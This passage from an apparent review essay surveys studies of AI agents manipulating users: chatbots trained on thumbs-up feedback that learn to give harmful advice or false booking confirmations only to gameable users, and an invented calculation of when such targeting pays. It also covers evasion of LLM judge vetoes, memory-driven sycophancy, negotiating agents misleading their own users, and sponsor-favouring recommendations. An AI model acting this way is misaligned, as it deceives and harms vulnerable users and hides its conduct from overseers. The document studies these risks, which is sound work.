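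Telling the chatbot which users are gullible might make them easy to target, so Williams and colleagues also tried less direct cues. Half of the users were gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and it did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. In another version, there were no notes, and the users' first messages revealed little about whether they were gameable. The chatbot struggled to target gameable users when it could answer only once, but not when the conversation had two turns.

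In the hardest case, both kinds of user opened with the same message, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their later messages. Its responses were harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

### When targeting pays

An invented example shows why the chatbot's ability to recognise gameable users matters. Suppose ordinary users give honest advice a thumbs-up 80% of the time and harmful advice 10% of the time. The 2% of users who are gameable do so 40% of the time for honest advice and 90% of the time for harmful advice. The average reward is then:

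| The agent's behaviour | Calculation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.4 | 0.792 |
| Harmful to everyone | 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.116 |
| Harmful only to gameable users | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.802 |

An agent that can't tell its users apart has to treat them alike. Honesty then gets far more reward than harm, because 98% of users aren't gameable, and their feedback also protects the 2% who are. An agent that recognises gameable users perfectly can get slightly more reward by harming them.

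A real agent would make mistakes. Let *d* be the share of gameable users it detects and *f* the share of ordinary users it wrongly takes for gameable. Compared with honesty towards everyone, it gains 0.5 on each gameable user it detects and loses 0.7 on each ordinary user it misjudges:

gain = 0.02 × 0.5 × d − 0.98 × 0.7 × f = 0.01d − 0.686f

This is positive only if f is below about 1.5% of d. An agent that detects 90% of gameable users loses 0.025 on average if it misjudges 5% of the others, but gains 0.002 if it misjudges only 1%. So in this example, a better user model turns the manipulation from an average loss into an average gain.

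Harmful advice raises the agent's expected reward once its estimated probability that a user is gameable exceeds 58%. The estimate starts at odds of 1 to 49, or 2%. Three independent cues, each three times as likely in a gameable user, bring the odds to 27 to 49, or 36%. A fourth brings them to 81 to 49, or 62%, which is above the threshold. An agent that reads someone's mail for weeks might see four such cues, though a chatbot may never see that many in one conversation. A longer record helps with predictions of this general kind. The system in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), which simulates how users react to content, became steadily more accurate as the history it received grew from 10 interactions to 150.

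The threshold also depends on how common gameable users are. If half of all users were gameable, targeting would raise the average rating as long as f was below 71% of d. The chatbot that saw identical first messages had an f of 20% and a d of 75%, so its f was 27% of its d. With the invented ratings, targeting at that error rate would raise the average rating if half the users were gameable, but lower it a lot if 2% were. Williams and colleagues likewise expected a chatbot that was unsure about its users to behave differently if the proportions changed.

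Even perfect targeting raises the average reward by only one percentage point, so a company that watched its average ratings would see a slight improvement. The gain disappears if phrasing the honest advice more kindly would earn 0.9 from gameable users too, because the agent could then please them without harming them.

### Tests and remedies

Williams and colleagues gave their chatbots standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. One sycophancy test adds a remark such as "I think the answer is…" to a quiz question and checks whether the chatbot's answer changes. Another asks for feedback on a poem or an argument that the user claims to like. The scores often didn't change even for chatbots that had learned to be harmful to everyone. The chatbot that targeted 2% of its users scored the same as before the training, as expected, since a quiz question contains no sign that the person asking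 is gullible.

The first remedy, mixing ordinary safety training into every round, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so the chatbot looked safer while giving much the same advice.

The second remedy was a veto, in which another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations before each round of training and removed those it judged harmful. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one with a written list of principles, one that scored harm on a five-point scale, and one that used the vetoed conversations as bad examples. The veto often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

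In therapy talk and political questions, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In booking assistance, the veto stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking if they were sure they wanted to go to New York in this weather. GPT-4o-mini often missed this, although it had been told that the user couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deception. Users may miss it too, because someone who decides to stay at home may never learn that the booking tool failed, while a traveller with a false confirmation finds out at the airport.

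The same kind of judge could check a finished chatbot for manipulation, but it would need the chatbot's answers to messages like those used in training, because other messages may lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. Normally only the developer has the training messages, so an outside auditor would find this difficult.

### Larger models and a different training method

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in three of Google's Gemma-2 models. The largest has 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) then tested eleven open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the same four settings, leaving out booking assistance. Half of the simulated users were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmful a model's answers were to gameable users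 than to the rest.

Larger models targeted gameable users less in therapy talk, where the rank correlation between model size and targeting was −0.84. In the other two settings, larger models targeted these users more, with correlations of +0.81 for action advice and +0.72 for political questions.

Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to differences between the settings. In therapy talk, the model acts as a therapist, and its instructions describe the gameable user as insecure and easily persuaded. In action advice, it is a general assistant and has to infer from the style of a message that the user wants validation. Larger models are probably better at this inference, which would increase their reward from targeting, as in the invented example. An explicit warning that someone is vulnerable may instead make a model with safety training more cautious. Williams and colleagues suspected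 the same when their chatbot learned faster from favourite colours than from gullibility.

In therapy conversations, the larger models also earned high ratings without doing harm. Simulated users rated the whole message, so a model could please them with its tone or with more personal advice. When a model can earn high ratings this way, it gains nothing from targeting users for manipulation.

The training method may have helped too. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same message (five in their case) and reinforces the better ones. With this method, a model can learn a harmful strategy only if it already uses it fairly often. Williams and colleagues picked the ten best conversations out of 160, so even a rare harmful answer could enter the training if it got a high rating.

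Eshuijs and colleagues also found that most existing safety tests could not predict which models would learn to target users. The exception was a sycophancy test in the action-advice setting, where models that were less sycophantic before training targeted gameable users less afterwards. Such a test might therefore be more useful for choosing a model to train than for checking the result.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the evidence about newer ones is indirect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian and McCarthy, 2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes language models more likely to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. The tests included simulated sales and customer service. Exploiting scoring flaws is a broader category than manipulating users, but it includes manipulating a susceptible user into giving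 a thumbs-up when user feedback is the score.

### Scripted users and real ones

The simulated users are the weakest part of this evidence. In the first experiments, their instructions made them reward harmful answers, the booking tool always failed, and users who took the chatbot's harmful advice had a good experience afterwards. Williams and colleagues concede that some of this is unrealistic. A chatbot can also learn a simulator's quirks. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that an agent earned higher rewards, and sooner, when its simulated user gave less varied replies, a sign that it had learned to exploit the user's predictable phrasing rather than become better at its task.

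Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. For that, it is enough that a small minority of real people sometimes reward harmful answers. Some people like to hear that they are right, others rate an answer before its bad effects appear, and no user can give a bad rating to an error she can't see. They also cite an experiment with real people by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead their evaluators about factual and coding questions. A model usually knows nothing about a paid annotator, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages and stored notes give it information about her that it could use to target her.

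This is a good answer to the objection that the result is impossible outside a simulation, but a weaker one on the 2%. In the invented example, targeting such a small group requires a very low rate of false alarms, and real gameable users may be much harder to recognise than simulated ones whose notes describe them as dependent on the chatbot.

Companies have trained models on real feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta used the "Love Reaction", a heart emoji that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. Han and colleagues trained a model on a million examples to predict these reactions, and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested the resulting chatbots on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version.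 Giving the predicted reactions a small weight in training increased Love Reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight increased them by 28%.

Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The predictor also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, because users rarely send a heart after a refusal. People often left a heart when they ended a conversation, and with too much weight on this reward, the chatbot began to repeat closing lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which earned hearts without making it more useful. But these lines were not tailored to particular users, and an average rise in hearts doesn't show whether a chatbot treats susceptible users differently.

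In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. (It also saw cases in which stored memories made the problem worse.)

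OpenAI's checks before the release were similar to those in the simulated experiments. The update generally did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it behaved slightly oddly, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because of users' positive signals. Since the update combined several changes, this case doesn't show how much of the effect came from the thumbs data.

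*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real user feedback without training a model on it. It looked at conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they risk leaving users less in control of their own beliefs or choices. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. A company that trained on those ratings would reward the kind of conversation it should avoid. However, the people who rate conversations are self-selected, and they may have liked these ones for other reasons, such as a warm tone.

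Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They suggest that this training could have caused the chatbots' behaviour. But companion platforms may also attract more people who are lonely or in distress, so the cases are weak evidence that the training was the cause.

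The real-world evidence therefore supports the experiment's finding that training on user reactions rewards answers that please people at the expense of good advice. The other finding, selective harm to the few users who reward it, has appeared only with simulated users, and this is the behavior that requires a user model.

### Whether manipulation needs intent

Nobody told the chatbot in the therapy experiment to manipulate anyone, and it may not have planned to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four criteria that a definition of manipulation can draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

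A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. One way to check is to draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the user. In booking assistance, the false confirmation makes the user believe that she has a ticket, and this belief improves her rating. All four learned behaviours meet this criterion. But an incentive alone is not manipulation, because a system may never learn the rewarded behaviour.

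Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her beliefs or behaviour. The false booking is clearly covert. Therapy talk is harder to classify, because the user sees the encouragement and was hoping for it. He doesn't see that the chatbot tells other people the opposite, or that it leaves out the risks because doing so has earned approval. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user, and pursuing his thumbs-up would fit that definition. But someone can notice that a salesman is flattering her and still give in, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) cautions against linking manipulation too closely to covertness, although it accepts covertness as a useful proxy.

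Whether a chatbot harmed a user depends on what would have happened otherwise. For these chatbots, a natural comparison is with the answers they gave before the training, which were mostly sound. By that standard, the pharmacist is worse off. The harm is less obvious on political questions, where a user who hears only agreement may keep the opinion he already had.

Intent is the most disputed of the four. Carroll and colleagues count a system as intending a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that attributing intent to a system doesn't excuse its designers. Without a criterion for intent, a harmful answer that a model gave once while trying out random responses would count as manipulation. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, and some philosophers think a person can manipulate someone without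 intending to, if they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it.

One practical test is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The therapy chatbot comes close to passing, since it changes its advice when only the user's character traits change, and those traits predict which advice will get a thumbs-up. This behaviour is systematic, so it can't be an accident. But the chatbot that targeted people who liked red didn't need a concept of gullibility. During training, encouragement was rewarded when the notes mentioned red, so the chatbot only had to apply a rule learned by trial and error. Moore and colleagues suspected something similar of o3 in their persuasion game.

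The argument in five premises requires only this systematic pattern. The pharmacist gets the same advice whether or not the chatbot planned it. Requiring evidence of a plan could also mean overlooking such behaviour. Williams and colleagues had one chatbot write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad before answering, and some of what it wrote looks like planning. The talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* quotes reasoning in which the chatbot decides to present a habit as a necessary evil and leave out its negative consequences.

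However, such text may not reflect what the network computes. It also rarely contained openly harmful motives. The chatbot almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what he had written, so a company that searched this reasoning for malicious plans would mostly have found concern for his well-being.

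## When knowing the user turns into agreeing with the user

Training on thumbs-up ratings is one source of the pressure in premise 4. Another is the agent's notes on what its user thinks. These can pull its answers towards what she already believes, even after training has ended and even if the agent has no plan to manipulate her.

Suppose a user asks her agent whether to put her savings into a friend's café. The agent has noted that she loves the idea, values loyalty, and has a lease that ends in spring. A personalised reply might warn her that she would have no deposit for a new flat, and suggest a smaller sum. A sycophantic reply would call the café a great idea and praise her loyalty. A manipulative reply might tell her that hesitating will hurt her friend, and offer to arrange a loan that earns the agent's maker a commission.

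All three replies draw on the notes, but they would differ in how they changed if she had disliked the idea. The personalised reply would still mention the deposit, because her lease would still end in spring. The sycophantic reply would praise her caution instead. The manipulative reply would still steer her towards the loan, perhaps with a different argument.

A user's opinion can also be a good reason to change an answer. If she has run restaurants for ten years, her enthusiasm is evidence about the café. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to judge how far an answer should move, given how confident the model was and how informative the user's statement is. But in ordinary conversation, both are usually unknown.

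### Agreeing with the user and sharing her outlook

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US college students use a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, sending it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from posts on a Reddit forum, whose members had judged each writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the majority of human annotators 81.5% of the time.

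Each model answered without context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile distilled from those conversations. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without context and the percentage-point change with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
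| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

In the first three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Three models also became 5 to 15 points more agreeable after unrelated conversations that contained no details about the user. The students rated how well two of the models had understood their personality, and the accuracy of that understanding made no significant difference. This kind of sycophancy therefore doesn't seem to need an accurate user model.

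A model does seem to need an accurate picture of a user's political outlook to mirror it. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each described possible US government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how close each description came to their own views. Giving the models the students' conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, the ratings were a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it had inferred nothing.

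### What the notes leave out

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) compared conversation notes with the full conversations they came from. They took 598 multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and everyday morality. For each, a language model invented a misconception that would lead to a wrong answer. Two models then acted out a short conversation in which a user asserted the misconception and an assistant politely corrected it.

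The researchers later put the question to a model along with either the whole conversation or the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. They counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context. The results for the moral questions were:

| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 notes | MemOS notes | Zep notes |
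|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The rates were much lower on science and medicine. GPT-5.2 switched on 1.5% of questions with the full conversation and on 2.8% to 4.3% with notes. The highest rate was 14.4%, for Qwen 3.5 with Mem0. MiniMax 2.5 did slightly better with MemOS notes than with the full conversation. On mathematics, Bensal and colleagues found no meaningful effect.

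The figures for the moral questions probably overstate the problem. In one question, a bully demands lunch money, and the user has said that it is safer to walk away. The answer scored as correct is to stand up to the bully. The source dataset leaves out controversial norms, but a model that recommends walking away may be respecting a reasonable preference. The science questions don't have this ambiguity.

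The notes can do more harm than the conversation because they often record what the user said and omit the assistant's reply. In one conversation, a user claimed that studies comparing the health of vegetarians and meat-eaters could ignore smoking because the two groups smoke about equally. The assistant objected that smoking often differs between the groups. Mem0 saved only the user's belief, and the model switched to the wrong answer. The model kept the right answer when it was given a summary that included the objection. The full conversation also shows the model that an assistant has already rejected the claim, which may make the model less likely to accept it.

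Bensal and colleagues varied the conversations to test this explanation. On the moral questions, Mem0's rate was almost the same whether the assistant had endorsed the misconception (43.7%) or firmly contradicted it (42.1%). With Zep, which keeps some of what the assistant says, the rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. Mem0 thus recorded a correction mainly when the user repeated it.

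The way the prompt introduces the conversation or notes also matters. With the full conversation under the heading "Available memories", the model switched on 21.4% of moral questions, compared with 12.6% under a minimal prompt. With the notes instead, the rates were 31.2% with the heading and 27.7% without it. The heading may lead the model to treat the text below it as relevant to the question.

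Summaries of very different lengths all led to less sycophancy than the notes, about half as much on average, so shortness alone doesn't explain the effect.

### A profile next to the question

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted only inappropriate agreement, meaning going along with a claim that calls for correction or qualification. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and sent them to 14 models. Without added context, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%.

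A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, raised the rate by 7.0 percentage points on average. A profile of another user had little effect. The rate rose in all 14 models, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

The researchers also inserted 32,000 tokens of conversation between the profile and the message. The profile then added 3.9 points if the conversation was about mathematics, science and coding, and 1.8 if it was the user's own, perhaps because the model could already learn much of what was in the profile from that conversation. The results suggest another reason why notes can be worse than a long history. A memory system puts notes right beside the question, while in a long conversation the user's opinion may be far from it.

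Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that people who compared chatbot answers for training data preferred the more agreeable ones only slightly, and often where agreement was appropriate. So a company that removed every undeserved reward for agreement from its training data might still see more sycophancy once it added user profiles.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems with questions that included factual errors related to a user's interests. On a scale where 100 means a model fully resists such errors, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 without memory and between 37.8 and 44.4 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 88.6 to between 55.8 and 62.0. With memory, the models also sided with the user more often in moral and social disputes.

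Hu and colleagues measured attention, which is how heavily a model weights different parts of its input. After adjusting for length, they found that the models gave retrieved notes more than twice the weight of the user's question. The memory systems also returned notes even when they contained nothing relevant. Heavy attention to the notes doesn't prove that they caused the sycophancy, but it fits the finding that they can crowd out the question.

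### Why the results differ

GPT-5.1 did not become more agreeable when given the students' profiles, but its successor, GPT-5.2, changed its answer on 41% of moral questions when it used Mem0. The difference probably has more to do with the information about the user than with the models. The profiles described the students in general, and the conflicts in that test came from strangers on Reddit, whereas Mem0's notes contained the user's opinion on the question being asked. A model could ignore a general profile and still change its answer to match an opinion the user had already given.

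The strong effect of those profiles on other models is harder to explain, because a mismatched profile did almost nothing in the Meta study. The instruction to personalise may be one reason. Another is that Jain and colleagues counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest wrongdoing, which could include merely tactful answers, whereas the Meta study checked whether a reply failed to challenge a specific claim. Unrelated text also had different effects in the two studies. It made three of Jain's models more agreeable but lowered the average rate in the Meta study by 1.5 points. Jain and colleagues used general factual and writing conversations as the unrelated text, while the Meta study used technical questions.

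OP-Bench gives less reason to blame note-taking in particular. For GPT-4o-mini, looking up stored passages led to about as much factual sycophancy as using Mem0's notes (scores of 38.6 and 44.4). But OP-Bench is based on conversations between two people, one of whom the researchers relabelled as the assistant. Those conversations were not designed to include corrections, so there may have been few corrections for the notes to omit.

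### Remedies

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0 with GPT-5.2. They also checked how well the model could still answer questions about long past conversations, since a memory system that forgets the user is of little use.

| Change | Switches on moral questions | Switches on science questions | Correct on recall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning that notes may contain misconceptions | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
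| Notes taken from the assistant's messages too | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summary of both sides instead of notes | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The second change was crude because the researchers got Mem0 to take notes on the assistant's messages by labelling them as the user's. Mem0 then recorded that the user held conflicting views, which reduced sycophancy but gave a false picture of the user. The summaries worked best, but the system had no way to reconcile a new summary with older ones, so contradictions could accumulate over months.

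Hu and colleagues had less success with five methods that filter or condense memories after the system retrieves them. The methods that most reduced over-personalisation, which includes irrelevant and repetitive use of memories as well as sycophancy, often made the models worse at recalling the user's information. The others preserved recall but helped little. Condensing may have worked better for Bensal and colleagues because they summarised the original conversation, which still contained the correction, while a method that starts from retrieved notes can't restore what the notes left out.

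An agent could also answer twice, once with the profile and once without it, and compare the results. Jain and colleagues suggest this comparison for detecting sycophancy, but they didn't test it as a remedy. In the café example, both answers should mention the investment's risk, and only the personalised one would mention the lease. If the risk appeared only in the answer without the profile, the agent would have reason to suspect it was flattering her. But *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* warns that reducing one kind of sycophancy, such as agreement with factual errors, may not reduce others, such as excessive praise for a user's work or moral views.

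### How agreement can build false confidence

These studies measured single answers, but over weeks, a user who hears agreement may become surer of her view, state it more often, and hear more agreement. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a formal model of this loop in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They were responding to cases like the accountant who began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. One organisation has documented almost 300 cases in which people became highly confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots.

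In the model, a user wonders whether vaccines are dangerous, and at first she considers it as likely as not. In fact, they are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so with a probability of 60%, and otherwise says they are safe.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Because vaccines are safe, each fact is reassuring with probability 3/5 and alarming with probability 2/5. If they were dangerous, the probabilities would be reversed.
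3. The chatbot chooses what to tell her. With probability π, it gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

A naive user thinks that the chatbot always picks facts at random. To her, an alarming fact is (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so it multiplies her odds by 1.5. One such fact moves her from 50% to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. A reassuring fact moves her back one step. Once she has heard twelve more alarming facts than reassuring ones, she is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which is Chandra and colleagues' threshold for a catastrophic delusional spiral.

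They simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π. Such spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of the users ended up convinced of the falsehood. A chatbot that made up random claims also misled some users, but fewer, because its errors didn't depend on their opinions.

Forbidding the chatbot to lie reduced the problem without eliminating it. A short calculation shows why. Suppose π = 1, but the chatbot can report only true facts. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it has at least one alarming fact to offer with probability 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64. If she says they are safe, it reports an alarming fact only when both are alarming, with probability (2/5)² = 0.16. If *q* is her current probability that vaccines are dangerous, then

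P(alarming fact) = 0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

At q = 0.5, she hears alarming facts 40% of the time, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But once q is above about 0.71, she hears them more than half the time and tends to drift further towards the false belief. If she starts out thinking both possibilities equally likely, hearing three more alarming facts than other facts is enough to take her past that point.

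Chandra and colleagues then modelled an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates π during the conversation. She fell into a spiral much less often. When the chatbot could make things up, the risk was highest at moderate levels of sycophancy, because she soon noticed and discounted a chatbot that almost always agreed with her. A sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts was harder for her to detect and misled her more often.

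Most of the effect comes from the naive user's false assumption. She calculates like an ideal Bayesian but treats hand-picked facts as a random sample. A Bayesian who starts at even odds and is right about how the chatbot selects its facts will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99. For the informed user, who doesn't know π, this mathematical limit applies to the average over all the values of π she considers possible. So the model gives a strong reason to worry about users who trust their agent to be impartial, and a weaker one about users who don't. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very low rate would affect many people if a billion used chatbots.

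The model also keeps π fixed, while real chatbots may become more sycophantic as a conversation goes on. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that in conversations with delusional users, longer runs of validating replies correlated with less safe responses later.

The chatbot in the model has no memory and responds only to the user's latest statement. Suppose it had saved a note that she thinks vaccines are dangerous, and tried to support that view in every round, even when she had just said they were safe. If it were limited to true facts, it would give her an alarming one 64% of the time. She would then tend to drift towards the false belief from the first round, and would no longer need a run of bad luck to pass the 71% mark. A single outdated note could have this effect if the agent kept trying to agree with it.

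All of the user's evidence in this model comes from the chatbot. A later model, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), allows for outside evidence, which, if strong enough, can reverse a false belief. A real user could get such evidence from her doctor or a newspaper. But if her agent summarises her mail and the news, it selects part of that evidence too.

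## Acting on the user's behalf, and outsiders who reach the user model

Other people's interests are a third possible source of the pressure in premise 4, along with feedback training and a habit of agreeing. When an agent sells a user's old bicycle, the buyer wants a low price. When it books her a flight, its maker may earn a commission from one of the airlines. When it reads her mail, some messages may come from strangers who want to influence the agent rather than her.

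### Negotiating for a user

An agent that represents its user has to report back to her, and she often can't check what it reports. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents negotiate with and without a user to consult, using seven games. Three were about the price of something, such as a used car, one was about splitting $100, one was about an engineer's hourly rate and contract length, and two were about dividing items that the two sides valued differently.

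In the version without a user, each agent read a description of what its user wanted and negotiated alone. In the other version, one agent had to ask its user, played by the language model GPT-5.6 Terra, what she wanted. The agent could consult her privately before and during the negotiation. She had to approve the final deal but couldn't see the messages between the two agents. Eight models took part in 11,200 negotiations.

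Agents that could consult a user won payouts 13.7% higher on average. The two games about dividing items showed no significant change. In the other games, the agents mostly held out longer and conceded less at a time. They also misrepresented what their users wanted. The share of negotiations in which an agent presented a flexible wish as a fixed condition rose from 2.9% to 17.4%. One user described her price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but her agent told the other side it was non-negotiable.

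Agents with a user also misbehaved more towards the other side, for example by misstating earlier offers or inventing urgency. In 14.3% of negotiations, they misled or pressured their own user. One agent urged its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so.

To find out what caused this, Pan and colleagues added users who took less part:

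| The user | Change in payout | Misbehaviour towards the other side | Misbehaviour towards the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | – | 2.6% | not possible |
| Present, but leaves everything to the agent | −0.3% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Gives advice only at the start | +7.0% | 4.1% | 8.8% |
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 5.5% | 14.3% |

The higher payouts depended on what the user told the agent, but much of the misbehaviour occurred even when the user only replied "I'll leave it to you". One agent told such a user it would make a counteroffer, but accepted the other side's proposal and then blamed "the system".

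This is weak evidence for premise 4, because the misbehaviour didn't serve anyone's interest. It had almost no correlation with the payout, and Pan and colleagues regard it as a failure rather than a tactic. The misbehaviour can still affect the user's decision, since she approves or rejects a deal based on what her agent tells her about it. She couldn't detect the problem by checking whether she got a good price.

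The rates varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved towards its user in 50.0% of negotiations and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. A language model judged the transcripts. The users were simulated, and real users might ask more questions. The two versions of the game also differed in how the agent learned what its user wanted, which may explain part of the change. Longer negotiations account for about a third of the increase in misbehaviour towards the other side.

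### Sponsors and operators

The company that runs an agent can influence it openly and legally through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's messages and that the user normally doesn't see. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what happens when these instructions favour a sponsor. They asked 23 models to recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much and was no better. The instructions suggested prioritising the sponsoring airlines but did not require it.

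Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. In further tests, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose that a recommendation was sponsored 89% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus 98% of the time. When a harmful sponsored service, such as a predatory loan, was relevant to the user's request, GPT-5.1 recommended it 71% of the time.

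The models also used what they could infer about the user. Details in the request suggested that she was either well off or disadvantaged. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to well-off users and 48.6% to disadvantaged ones. The difference was much larger for Gemini 3 Pro (74% and 27%) and almost absent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

This pattern doesn't necessarily mean the models were exploiting wealthy users. An extra $300 matters much less to someone with $200,000 than to someone with $400, so a model that tried to balance the user's welfare against the company's profit would also recommend the expensive flight more often to the wealthier user. Still, she pays more for an equivalent flight because of what the model inferred about her, and she probably wouldn't agree to that if she knew.

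Wu and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves, so their results don't show how any company's advertising works in practice. But the main finding seems robust. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) largely reproduced it with twelve models and also looked for ways for users to protect themselves. The most effective was a request of about thirty tokens, which reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. But a user has to think of making such a request, and she has no chance to make it if the agent books the flight without showing her the options.

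### Whether people notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested sponsored recommendations on 2,012 people who often read e-books. Each participant chose a book from a real catalogue, in which the researchers had randomly marked one book in five as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and the others used a chatbot running on one of five recent models. A detection score measured how well participants could tell which books the system had promoted.

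| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

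Most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote about the books. Showing the sponsored books first made no significant difference compared with the search page, but instructions to persuade nearly tripled the rate. The labels did not significantly reduce it. A chatbot that had to hide its intent persuaded fewer people but still did much better than the search page.

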